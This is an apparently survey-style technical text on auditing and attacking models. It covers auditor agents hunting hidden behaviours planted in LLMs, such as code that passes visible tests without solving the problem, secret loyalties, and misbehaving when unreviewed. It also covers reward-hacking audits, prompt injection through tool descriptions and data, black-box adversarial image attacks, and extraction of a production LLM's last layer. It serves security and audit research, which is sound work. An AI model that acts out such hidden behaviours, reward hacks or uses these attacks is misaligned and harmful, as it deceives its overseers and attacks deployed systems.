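The auditor agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeded if a judge decided that at least one was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of target and tool.

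Three of the tools change the form of the query. Prefilling fixes the first words of the target's reply, user sampling has the target write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a plain document with no chat format. In the scaffolded versions of these tools, a helper model writes many varied inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
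|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (altering activations to make answers more honest) | 22.3% |

The best result, from scaffolded text completion, depends heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model. The tool found 86.6% and 82.6% of behaviours in the two groups of models trained on documents, but only about 31% on average in those trained on transcripts. This is probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to describe that behaviour when it continues a document. On the hardest group, which was trained on transcripts and then with KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did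 worse. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a real model would acquire a hidden behaviour, so the 58% average is a poor forecast of how an audit would go.

White-box tools helped in some cases. When a model trained on documents was hiding scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found it in one of 16 runs using plain chat and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features related to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 runs with scaffolded text completion and in 15 with scaffolded prefilling, neither of which needs access to activations.

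The scoring was generous, since the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The success rates also cover only models with planted behaviours, so they don't show how often the agent would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reused the AuditBench agent to look for planted preferences and scored it more strictly. The agent's final report had to name the exact preference, such as a particular soft drink, and "the model seems biased" counted as a failure.

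### Why useful tools failed in the agent's hands

Sheshadri and colleagues first tested their tools separately, by checking whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that passed did not help the agent, partly because it didn't use them. When it had text completion without scaffolding, in two thirds of runs it never called the tool. For the behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, the agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. With prefilling, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have used anyway.

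Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent about a third as many queries of their own as agents with plain chat. Half of these agents used their queries to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which had nothing to do with most of the planted behaviours. Petri still helped with behaviour that takes several turns to appear. With its transcripts, the agent found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Honesty steering was worse, because the steered models often generated confessions to faults they didn't have.

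Agents sometimes drew the wrong conclusion even when they had the right evidence. Petri's summaries of one model described it growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but agents reported it as sycophancy. In another case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features for the format of programming-contest problems. The target's hidden habit was to write code that passed the visible tests without solving the problem, but the agents asked it general questions about puzzles instead of giving it a problem to solve. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a more capable agent might make fewer of these mistakes.

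### Checking that the behaviour is there

An agent may be right to find nothing odd in a model if the attempt to plant a behaviour failed. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that all 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviour more often than the original model did. They also released versions based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, and Kane and colleagues screened 13 of those before using them. Kane and colleagues decided in advance that a model had to show its behaviour in more than 50% of answers to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than ordinary Qwen3-14B, with the 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points.

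Only seven of the 13 passed. The failures included secret loyalty to Russia, deference to mistaken users, flattery and self-promotion. The success rates in the table are unaffected because they come from the Llama models, in which the agent reliably found several behaviours with plain chat, including flattery and self-promotion. But anyone who tests an auditing tool on the Qwen versions should first check that each one shows the intended behaviour, or they may blame the tool for missing something that hardly ever happens.

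Kane and colleagues were testing a way to detect a hidden behaviour without finding the prompt that triggers it. They assume that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has a tendency towards it. The tester collects a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them briefly, updating only a random fraction $p$ of the trainable weights. A judge then scores how strongly the model shows the behaviour in answers to new prompts. If $e_p$ is that score, and $e_1$ is the score after training all the trainable weights, the measure is

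$$R_p=\frac{e_p}{e_1}.$$

If $p$ is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour. At values in between, a model that already has the behaviour should score higher than one that doesn't. Chowdhury and colleagues had searched extensively for prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B misbehave. They found some that led it to claim it had run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights, $R_p$ was 0.64 for falsely claiming to have run code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

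The method also separated all seven screened AuditBench models from ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when $p$ was 10% to 20%. The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For example, those used for the model that was sceptical of AI laws were arguments for releasing powerful AI quickly. A separate test used five models built to misbehave only when nobody was reviewing their answers. Fine-tuning could distinguish them from normal models, but ten kinds of prompting attack could not.

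These are good results on favourable cases, since the screening had kept only the models with the clearest behaviour. Kane and colleagues did not measure how often the method misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there. The method requires the model's weights, or at least a service that lets outsiders fine-tune the model in this way. The tester has to guess the behaviour in advance, and a positive result doesn't show when the behaviour appears. She could use the method to decide which behaviours are worth a long search with an auditor agent.

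### How the auditor's instructions change the score

Two audits of the same model for the same behaviour can give very different scores. Slater and colleagues used Petri to test coding agents for three behaviours: obeying harmful instructions mixed in with harmless ones, sycophancy, and reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The auditor had either Petri's normal instructions alone, a real software project to draw on, or transcripts of the target taking a related benchmark. Each combination got 20 runs of up to 60 turns. The table gives the average reward hacking scores, on a scale from 1 to 10.

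| Auditor and target | Nothing extra | Software project | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol testing Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok testing DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok testing Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across the four pairs, transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher score by 24.7, and the software project multiplied them by 0.28. A run with a 50% chance of scoring above some level with nothing extra would have a 96% chance with transcripts and a 22% chance with the project.

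Slater and colleagues found that giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract, a short summary of what it measures, produced most of the increase seen with transcripts. The transcripts had therefore mainly helped the auditor learn how to set up an impossible task, rather than learn the target's weaknesses. They had no such effect when the researchers switched to another team's description of reward hacking, but the reduction from supplying real code reappeared in three of the four pairs.

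Real code may lower scores by tying the auditor to a scenario poorly suited to the behaviour. It may also lower them by making the scenario more convincing, since a model might take shortcuts in an obvious exercise that it would avoid in real work. The judges' realism ratings rose noticeably only in the two pairs where Grok was the auditor, and those are the pairs whose scores fell. This fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

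For the other two behaviours, Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect. The evidence on harmful instructions is thin because GPT-5.6 Sol often refused to run those audits, which left only the two pairs with Grok as auditor. The sycophancy scores still show how easily a comparison can change. With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek scored 5.7 and Grok 3.4, so Grok looked much less sycophantic. With the software project added, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0. The second difference is small enough to be chance, but a tester who ran only that version would have had no reason to prefer Grok. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models in a pilot study. Published scores should also name the auditor and list everything it had to work with.

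### Spending a small query budget

Long audits are expensive, and a company may need to test dozens of models, or one model with many different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives it). Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, asked how much a tester can learn about a model from a few queries if she has already tested other models thoroughly. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model break its own rules. They measured how often each of 79 models broke its rules on a full test of 2,622 prompts, nearly all of them jailbreak attempts.

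With ten random prompts, simple counting is imprecise. If a model gives in half the time, the standard error is 16 percentage points. Helm and colleagues improved on it by looking for models that respond similarly. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two models is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert\mu_j-\mu'_j\rVert^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts, and $\mu_j$ and $\mu'_j$ are the two models' average answers to prompt $j$ in this form. From these distances they placed the models on a map with eight dimensions and predicted a new model's susceptibility from its position. The final estimate was a weighted average of this prediction and the simple count.

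The combined estimate gave the simple count a weight of 17% with one prompt and 84% with 50. Suppose a new model gives in to the only prompt it receives, and similar models suggest a rate of 30%. The simple count is 100%, while the combined estimate is $0.17\times100\%+0.83\times30\%$, or about 42%.

Helm and colleagues then tried to pick out the most susceptible quarter of models. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. The combined estimate scored 0.84 with ten prompts and 0.94 with 50, but the simple count did almost as well with 50. Using the other models reduced the average error in the estimated rate by about five points with five prompts, and by only 0.3 points with 50. The map is therefore worth building mainly when you can run only about ten queries per model or fewer.

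Prompts with no harmful content placed models on the map about as well as a typical category of harmful ones did, so testers may be able to do some of this screening without sending attacks. The measured success rate also depended on the judge. A simple judge counted any answer of ten characters or more as a success for the attacker unless it contained one of 30 refusal phrases. A language-model judge gave lower success rates, but the two ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87. Helm and colleagues drew all the prompts at random and leave the choice of better ones to future work. A natural first choice would be prompts on which the already tested models disagree.

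Testers of agents that use software tools also have to choose where to place hostile text, because it can reach the agent through several channels. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran paired trials on 13 models. They put the same text either in the data that a tool returned or in the tool's description, and kept everything else the same. Gemini 3 Flash followed the hidden instructions in 8.8% of trials when they were in the data and 74.6% when they were in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. In 35 of the 78 pairs of models, the safer model on one channel was not the safer one on the other.

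A tester who can try only one channel could use earlier results to choose it. Sakib and colleagues had trials from four settings: banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. For each model, they set one setting aside, found which channel had been more vulnerable in the other three, and tested that channel in the setting they had left out.

| Channel tested | Average attack success |
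|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 31.5% |
| Tool data only | 37.5% |
| Channel chosen from the other three settings | 44.0% |
| The worse channel every time, known only afterwards | 46.5% |

The rule chose the more vulnerable channel 76.9% of the time. Following it gave an attack success rate 6.6 percentage points higher than testing only the data channel, but the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from −1.5 to 18.2, so the rule may not help with other models. Most of the possible gain came from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Without those two, even choosing the right channel every time would have added only 2.1 points.

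The 46.5% is probably somewhat too high, because the larger of two noisy measurements tends to overstate the true rate. If both channels had a true rate of 50% and the tester made 25 independent attempts on each, the larger result would average about 56%. The rule avoids this bias by using separate trials to choose the channel, but it needs earlier results for the same model. Sakib and colleagues found that a preference for one channel did not carry over reliably to models from another provider, so a tester with a model from a new provider should try both channels.

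## Measuring how few queries it takes to change a decision

An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model's answer changes even though the correct answer does not. A tester who has the model's weights can find one quickly by following the gradient. An outsider who can only send images to a service has to use trial and error, so the number of queries needed is one measure of how exposed the service is. Testers use black-box access to estimate what such an outsider could do. White-box tests are still better for finding the worst case, because someone with the weights can also send queries.

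An image $x'$ counts as an adversarial example for $x$, whose correct label is $y$, if

$$f(x')\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$, or perturbation size, replaces a human check that the image still shows the same thing. Testers usually measure it in one of two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, so with values scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 lets each value change by about 13 of 255 brightness steps. The $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an $\ell_2$ limit of 10 lets every value change by about 6.6 steps, or the values in one small patch change by much more.

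### Searching with scores

If the service returns a probability for each class, the tester can track the margin $m(x)$, the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability among the other classes. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. The simplest way to find which changes lower the margin is to alter one pixel value by a small amount $h$ and divide the resulting change in the margin by $h$, which is called a finite difference. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so estimating a single gradient this way takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unaltered image, and an attack may need many gradients.

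Random directions are much cheaper. The tester nudges the whole image in a random direction $u_b$, notes how the margin changes, and averages $B$ such directions, each weighted by its effect:

$$\hat g=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{m(x+hu_b)-m(x)}{h}\,u_b.$$

With $d$ pixel values, the cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{B/(B+d)}$. For 1,000 directions it is 0.08, so a small step along the estimate changes the margin only 8% as much as an equally long step along the gradient. But the estimate takes 1,001 queries instead of 150,529, so it makes about 12 times as much progress per query. Attacks can also succeed with a poor estimate. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, cite earlier experiments in which knowing only whether to raise or lower the 20% to 30% of values with the largest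 gradients gave success rates above 70%.

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses scores without estimating a gradient. It covers the image with faint vertical stripes, then recolours one randomly placed square at a time and keeps each change that lowers the margin. The researchers tested it on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. It fooled ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on every photograph the model had classified correctly, with a median of 11 queries and a mean of 73. For another classifier, VGG-16, the median was 1, so the stripes alone fooled it at least half the time.

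### Searching with labels alone

A tester who sees only labels learns nothing from most small changes to an input, because the label stays the same. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that the search therefore has to stay close to the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the label.

Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts with an image the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. It tries small random changes that bring the image closer to the original, and keeps those that leave the answer wrong. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge found that its perturbations were about as small as those from the best gradient-based attacks. But on ResNet-50, it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per image to converge.

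*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) wastes fewer answers. It first bisects between the misclassified image and the original to find a point next to the boundary. It then adds random nudges to that point, multiplies each nudge by $+1$ if the model's answer is wrong and $-1$ if it is right, and averages the results. The average points away from the correct class. The attack takes a step in that direction, bisects back towards the original, and repeats. If the boundary is locally flat and the starting point lies exactly on it, 1,000 labels give a cosine of about 0.065, not far below the 0.08 from 1,000 scores. Most of the extra queries needed when only labels are available go to reaching the boundary and staying there.

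Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distance from the original after a given number of queries to ResNet-50.

| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong answer | 36.9 | 32.0 | 2.7 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong answer | 9.8 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| HopSkipJump, one chosen wrong answer | 72.0 | 38.8 | 11.0 |

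A query count means little without the distance at which the attack stopped. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report a median of only 4,555 queries for Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, partly because they stopped at an $\ell_2$ distance of 10, while Brendel and colleagues continued until the perturbation stopped shrinking. The stopping point doesn't fully explain the low count, since in the table the same attack is still at a distance of 32 after 5,000 queries. The two teams probably used different settings or code, so a test report should specify the settings and code used.

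### Plotting success against the query budget

The result to report is a curve. The tester fixes $\varepsilon$, takes $n$ inputs that the model classifies correctly, and records $T_i$, the number of queries the attack needed to find an adversarial example for input $i$. If it never found one, $T_i$ is infinite. The success rate at budget $Q$ is

$$S(Q)=\frac{|\{i:T_i\le Q\}|}{n}.$$

Suppose the same attack gives these success rates on two models:

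| Query budget | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 45% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 90% |

Model B is safer for a service that cuts users off after 100 queries, and A is safer if outsiders can send 10,000. A's curve has flattened, so a bigger budget probably won't help this attack, though another attack might break the remaining 54%. B's curve may still be rising, in which case its 90% success rate depends as much on where the tester stopped as on the model. The tester converts a success rate into accuracy under attack by multiplying the model's ordinary accuracy by $1-S(Q)$. If A normally gets 80% of inputs right, it gets about 43% right against an attacker with 10,000 queries per input.

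Many papers report the average number of queries per success, which leaves out failures and so can make a worse attack appear to need fewer queries. On the classifier Inception v3, with an $\ell_2$ limit of 5, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and an older attack, SimBA, averaged 651. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. When Andriushchenko and colleagues counted only the images on which every attack they compared succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

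A single perturbation size can mislead in the same way. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) shows pairs of defences in which one does better at the usual $\varepsilon$ and the other does better at larger values, so a tester should plot the curve for several sizes. The tester also needs enough images, because with 100 images and a success rate of 50%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 percentage points.

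### When a weak attack makes a model look strong

One adversarial example proves that a model can fail within $\varepsilon$, but a failed search shows only that the attack used didn't find one. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran several attacks on a digit classifier that had undergone adversarial training, meaning it was trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The training used $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, while the test used $\ell_2$ perturbations of size up to 2.5. The black-box attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image.

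| Attack | Access | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | Scores | 94.9% |
| SimBA | Scores | 75.8% |
| Projected gradient descent, one start | White-box | 69.2% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 starts | White-box | 36.0% |
| Bandits | Scores | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 2.4% |

A tester who had run only SignHunter would have called this model highly robust. The white-box attack did badly because the model's gradients are a poor guide to where it fails, which is called gradient masking. When a black-box attack beats a white-box one at the same $\varepsilon$, the white-box attack has missed failures that a tester with the weights could also have found.

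Some defences work mainly by hiding gradients. In defensive distillation, developers train a network with its raw scores divided by a temperature $T$, then use the network without the division. Suppose $T$ is 20 and the network learns to give one of two classes a probability of 88%. The raw scores must then differ by about 40. Without the division, that difference gives a probability within $10^{-17}$ of 1, which a computer will normally round to exactly 1. Small changes to the image then don't alter the output, so both gradients and finite differences come out as zero.

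Defensive distillation initially cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but it hardly moved the decision boundary. When Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, they found that the defence raised the median squared distance to an adversarial example only from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on handwritten digits. On small colour photographs, the distance roughly doubled but was still tiny. Chen and colleagues fooled a distilled digit classifier on 86% of images with 1,000 queries each, at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3. At the same limit, they fooled an adversarially trained classifier on only 11% of images, even with 50,000 queries each, so adversarial training had done more than hide gradients.

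Defences that add randomness can give the same input different labels, which disrupts bisection. Chen and colleagues had to make their bisection coarser for this reason. A tester should also send each supposed adversarial example several times, because a single wrong answer may be due to chance.

The choice of attack still matters. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. At an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255, one model's accuracy was about 50% against each of three query-based attacks, but 100% against a transfer attack, which builds adversarial examples on a surrogate model and then tries them on the target. Two of the query-based attacks used only labels and did as well as Square Attack, which used probabilities, so hiding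 the probabilities would not have protected this model.

Three results so close to one half could mean that the model failed on nearly all blank bubbles and almost no filled ones, or the reverse. A tester should report results for blank and filled bubbles separately, because reading a blank bubble as filled can add a vote. Acharya and colleagues also printed and scanned 20,000 adversarial examples, and found a larger gap between digital and physical results than earlier white-box attacks had shown. A digital success rate is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate on paper ballots.

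Testers usually compensate for a weak attack by running several and counting an image as broken if any of them succeeds. *BlackboxBench*, a collection of code and results by Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), includes 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer-based ones. A tester who combines attacks has to add up their queries. If three attacks each get 1,000 queries, the combined success rate should be plotted at 3,000, because an outsider wouldn't know in advance which attack would work.

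### Counting the queries that raise an alarm

Many classifiers exist to block something, such as malware or indecent images. An upload that the filter accepts costs the sender almost nothing, but one that it blocks may get their account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

$$Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of one that the filter blocks. In their tests of five label-only attacks, half or more of the queries were flagged, because a search along the boundary keeps landing on the blocked side. HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach an $\ell_2$ distance of 10, and 953 of them were flagged. If a platform closed an account after ten blocked uploads, an attacker would need 96 accounts to get one image through. Score-based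 attacks that start from the blocked image and stop at the first success, such as Square Attack, have every query flagged except the last.

Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both the flagged and total query counts, so that readers can weigh them for their own system. The total matters because an attack that triggers fewer alarms may need far more queries. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), earlier attacks of this kind could make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. A service may also detect the repetition itself. The detector in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) needed only about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet images.

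### How far the older query counts still hold

An older attack's query count still shows that an undefended classifier can be attacked with that many queries, but a newer attack may need far fewer. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump took a median of 3,591 queries to reach an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 8/255 on ResNet-50, and a later label-only attack called RayS took 328. Liu and colleagues describe further reductions from using better starting points and from comparing two directions without measuring the exact distance to the boundary along each. HopSkipJump and Square Attack are still used as baselines, including in *Contract And Conquer* (2026), which compares attacks by their success within a fixed number of queries.

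Earlier query counts don't carry over to robust models. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, 2024) tested 13 black-box attacks against eight defences on ImageNet, and even the most advanced attacks struggled against simple adversarially trained models. Most earlier comparisons used weak defences, so they probably overstate how easily an outsider could fool a well-defended classifier.

On vision-language models, which answer in text about an image, *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025) reports success rates of 5% to 50%, depending on the model, with 1,000 queries and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 32/255. Square Attack had fooled ResNet-50, an older image classifier, on every image with a limit less than half as large, but the tasks and attacks differ too much to show how much more robust the newer models are. Results also varied widely between models in *Breaking the weakest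 link to evade vision language models* (2026), where attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer succeeded about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision and more than 45% on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger perturbation sizes. That paper measures success against perturbation size, so its figures can't be placed on a query curve.

An attacker can also do part of the search on public models before sending the first query. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) found that using more surrogate models improved a label-only attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. In the 2025 tests of vision-language models, adversarial examples made on three public CLIP models worked surprisingly well on OpenAI's GPT models without further search, but had limited success on Anthropic's Claude models. If the target resembles a public model, the success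 rate can already be high at a budget of one query, and a test that starts every search from scratch will miss this.

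## Measuring how much of a model can be copied through queries

Model extraction aims to copy a model closely or recover its parameters. A surrogate that helps someone fool a classifier is also a copy, but a rough one.

Whether a copy is good depends on its purpose. A competitor who wants a product cares about accuracy, the share of inputs that the copy gets right. Someone preparing an attack on the target, or an auditor who needs a stand-in to study, cares about fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the target, mistakes included. For a target $f$, a copy $\hat f$ and $n$ test inputs,

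$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{|\{i:\hat f(x_i)=f(x_i)\}|}{n}.$$

Suppose the target sorts 1,000 inputs into two classes and gets 90% right. A copy that also gets 90% right, but makes its 100 mistakes on different inputs, has a fidelity of only 80%. A copy with 98% fidelity could have an accuracy anywhere from 88% to 92%.

The most demanding goal is to recover the parameters, or at least a network that gives the same output for every possible input. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) calls this functionally equivalent extraction and uses "fidelity" for agreement between the copy and the original on a particular kind of data. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) uses "fidelity" for the stricter goal, so a reported fidelity needs a definition.

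### Solving for the weights of a small model

A logistic model with two features has three parameters, the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and the bias $b$. It returns a probability $p$ for "yes" that satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b.$$

The left side is the log-odds, so each score gives one linear equation in the three unknowns, and three well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. If the model returns 0.269 at (0,0), 0.731 at (1,0) and 0.119 at (0,1), the log-odds are −1, 1 and −2. The first equation gives $b=-1$. Moving from (0,0) to (1,0) raises the log-odds by 2, so $w_1=2$, and moving from (0,0) to (0,1) lowers them by 1, so $w_2=-1$. Solving for a model with 100 features would take 101 queries.

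Rounding the scores makes the solution less exact. The last column below gives the copy's fidelity, measured as how often its yes-or-no answers match the original model's, on inputs spread evenly over the square from (0,0) to (1,1).

| Scores returned | $b$ | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.269, 0.731, 0.119 | −1.000 | 1.999 | −1.002 | 99.9% |
| 0.27, 0.73, 0.12 | −0.995 | 1.989 | −0.998 | 99.9% |
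| 0.3, 0.7, 0.1 | −0.847 | 1.695 | −1.350 | 90.7% |

Rounding the scores to two decimals gives almost no protection. Rounding to one decimal makes the copy somewhat less accurate, but a copier can get around this by finding the inputs where the rounded score changes. The score switches from 0.4 to 0.5 where the true probability is 0.45, and from 0.5 to 0.6 where it is 0.55. With $x_2=0$, these switches occur at $x_1\approx0.4$ and $x_1\approx0.6$. The log-odds rise by 0.4 over this distance of 0.2, so $w_1$ is 2. Bisection finds both points to within 1/1024 in about twenty queries.

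If a service returns only labels, queries can't reveal how quickly the probability changes as an input moves away from the boundary. Here the boundary is the line $2x_1-x_2-1=0$, and multiplying all three parameters by ten makes the probability change faster but leaves every label the same. The line itself is still easy to find, because two points determine it. Bisecting along $x_2=0$ gives the boundary point (0.5, 0), and bisecting along $x_2=0.5$ gives (0.75, 0.5). This takes about two dozen queries, compared with three when the service returns probabilities, and produces a copy that matches at least 99.8% of labels on the square.

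### Explanations as a leak

Some services return explanations with their predictions, and an explanation can reveal as much as many ordinary queries. Suppose the service also returns the gradient of the probability with respect to each feature. For a logistic model, this gradient is $p(1-p)$ times the weights. At (0,0) it is (0.393, −0.197), and dividing by $0.269\times0.731$ gives the weights 2 and −1. The score from the same query then gives the bias, so one query is enough to recover the model, however many features it has.

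A counterfactual explanation reveals nearly as much. Measured by straight-line distance, the closest point to (0,0) where this model changes its answer is (0.4, −0.2). The shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so this one point reveals the boundary's position and direction. A counterfactual found with the MAD distance, which Wachter and colleagues prefer, would reveal less because it usually changes only one feature.

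Gradients also help in copying neural networks. According to Carlini and colleagues, Milli and colleagues showed in 2019 that someone who can get the gradients of a small two-layer network can reconstruct it almost bit for bit. The network has to use ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum or zero, whichever is larger.

### Why full recovery works only on small networks

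A copier can also recover ReLU networks from outputs alone, because such a network is linear except where a unit switches on or off. Suppose a network has one unit and computes $3\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2-1)$. Where the unit is off, the output is constant. Where it is on, the output rises by 6 for each unit of $x_1$ and falls by 3 for each unit of $x_2$. The change in slope, (6, −3), is proportional to the unit's weights, (2, −1). The copier finds the bend by bisection, estimates the slopes on each side with finite differences, and repeats this for any other units. She can't tell a unit with weights (2, −1) and a factor of 3 from one with weights (6, −3) and a factor of 1, but both give identical outputs.

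*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a direct extraction attack that produced a copy agreeing with the target network on 100% of test samples. Every adversarial example the researchers transferred had the same effect on both networks. They list scaling up the method as an open problem.

If the model returns only labels, the copier can't see slopes, but she can still map the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces that meet where units switch on or off. Finding the direction of one piece in $d$ dimensions takes $d$ boundary points. If each point takes ten queries, one piece would take about 1.5 million queries for a classifier of 224 by 224 colour images, and a large network has a vast number of pieces.

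None of these methods extends to a production language model. Carlini and colleagues explain that such models take tokens as inputs, so an attacker can't change an input slightly to measure a slope. They also use other activation functions, contain components such as attention that the attacks can't handle, return outputs of limited precision, and are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted so far.

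### Recovering the last layer of a production language model

Carlini and colleagues got round these obstacles by attacking only the final layer, where a language model is linear. For a prompt $p$, the earlier layers produce a hidden state $g(p)$, a list of $h$ numbers. The final layer multiplies it by a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the $l$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z(p)=W\,g(p).$$

The results, called logits, are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. The vocabulary size $l$ is much larger than the hidden state's dimension $h$. In Meta's first LLaMA models, $l$ is 32,000 and $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192.

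A toy model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers shows how logits can reveal the hidden size. Let the rows of $W$ be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). A prompt with hidden state (1, 0) gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 2), and one with hidden state (0, 1) gives (0, 1, 1, −1). A third prompt, with hidden state (2, 3), gives (2, 3, 5, 1), which is twice the first list plus three times the second. The logits for any other prompt are also a weighted sum of the first two lists. Someone who sees only logits can therefore find the hidden size by counting the linearly independent lists, which gives the rank of the matrix whose rows are these lists.

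Real outputs contain small rounding errors, which make every list look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a singular value decomposition, which measures how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looked for a sudden drop in that variation. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, they saw no drop with fewer than 2,048 prompts. With more prompts, the drop appeared almost exactly at 2,048. For GPT-2 Small, which has a hidden size of 768, the method reported 757. This was correct in a sense, because the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

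The same decomposition recovers the final layer $W$, but only up to an unknown $h\times h$ matrix $G$. If $Q$ is the matrix of answers with one column per prompt, and $Q=U\Sigma V^\top$, then $U\Sigma=WG$. A model with final layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}g(p)$ would return the same logits, so an attacker can't distinguish the two models from their answers. After allowing for $G$, the recovered weights of six open models were off by less than a thousandth on average.

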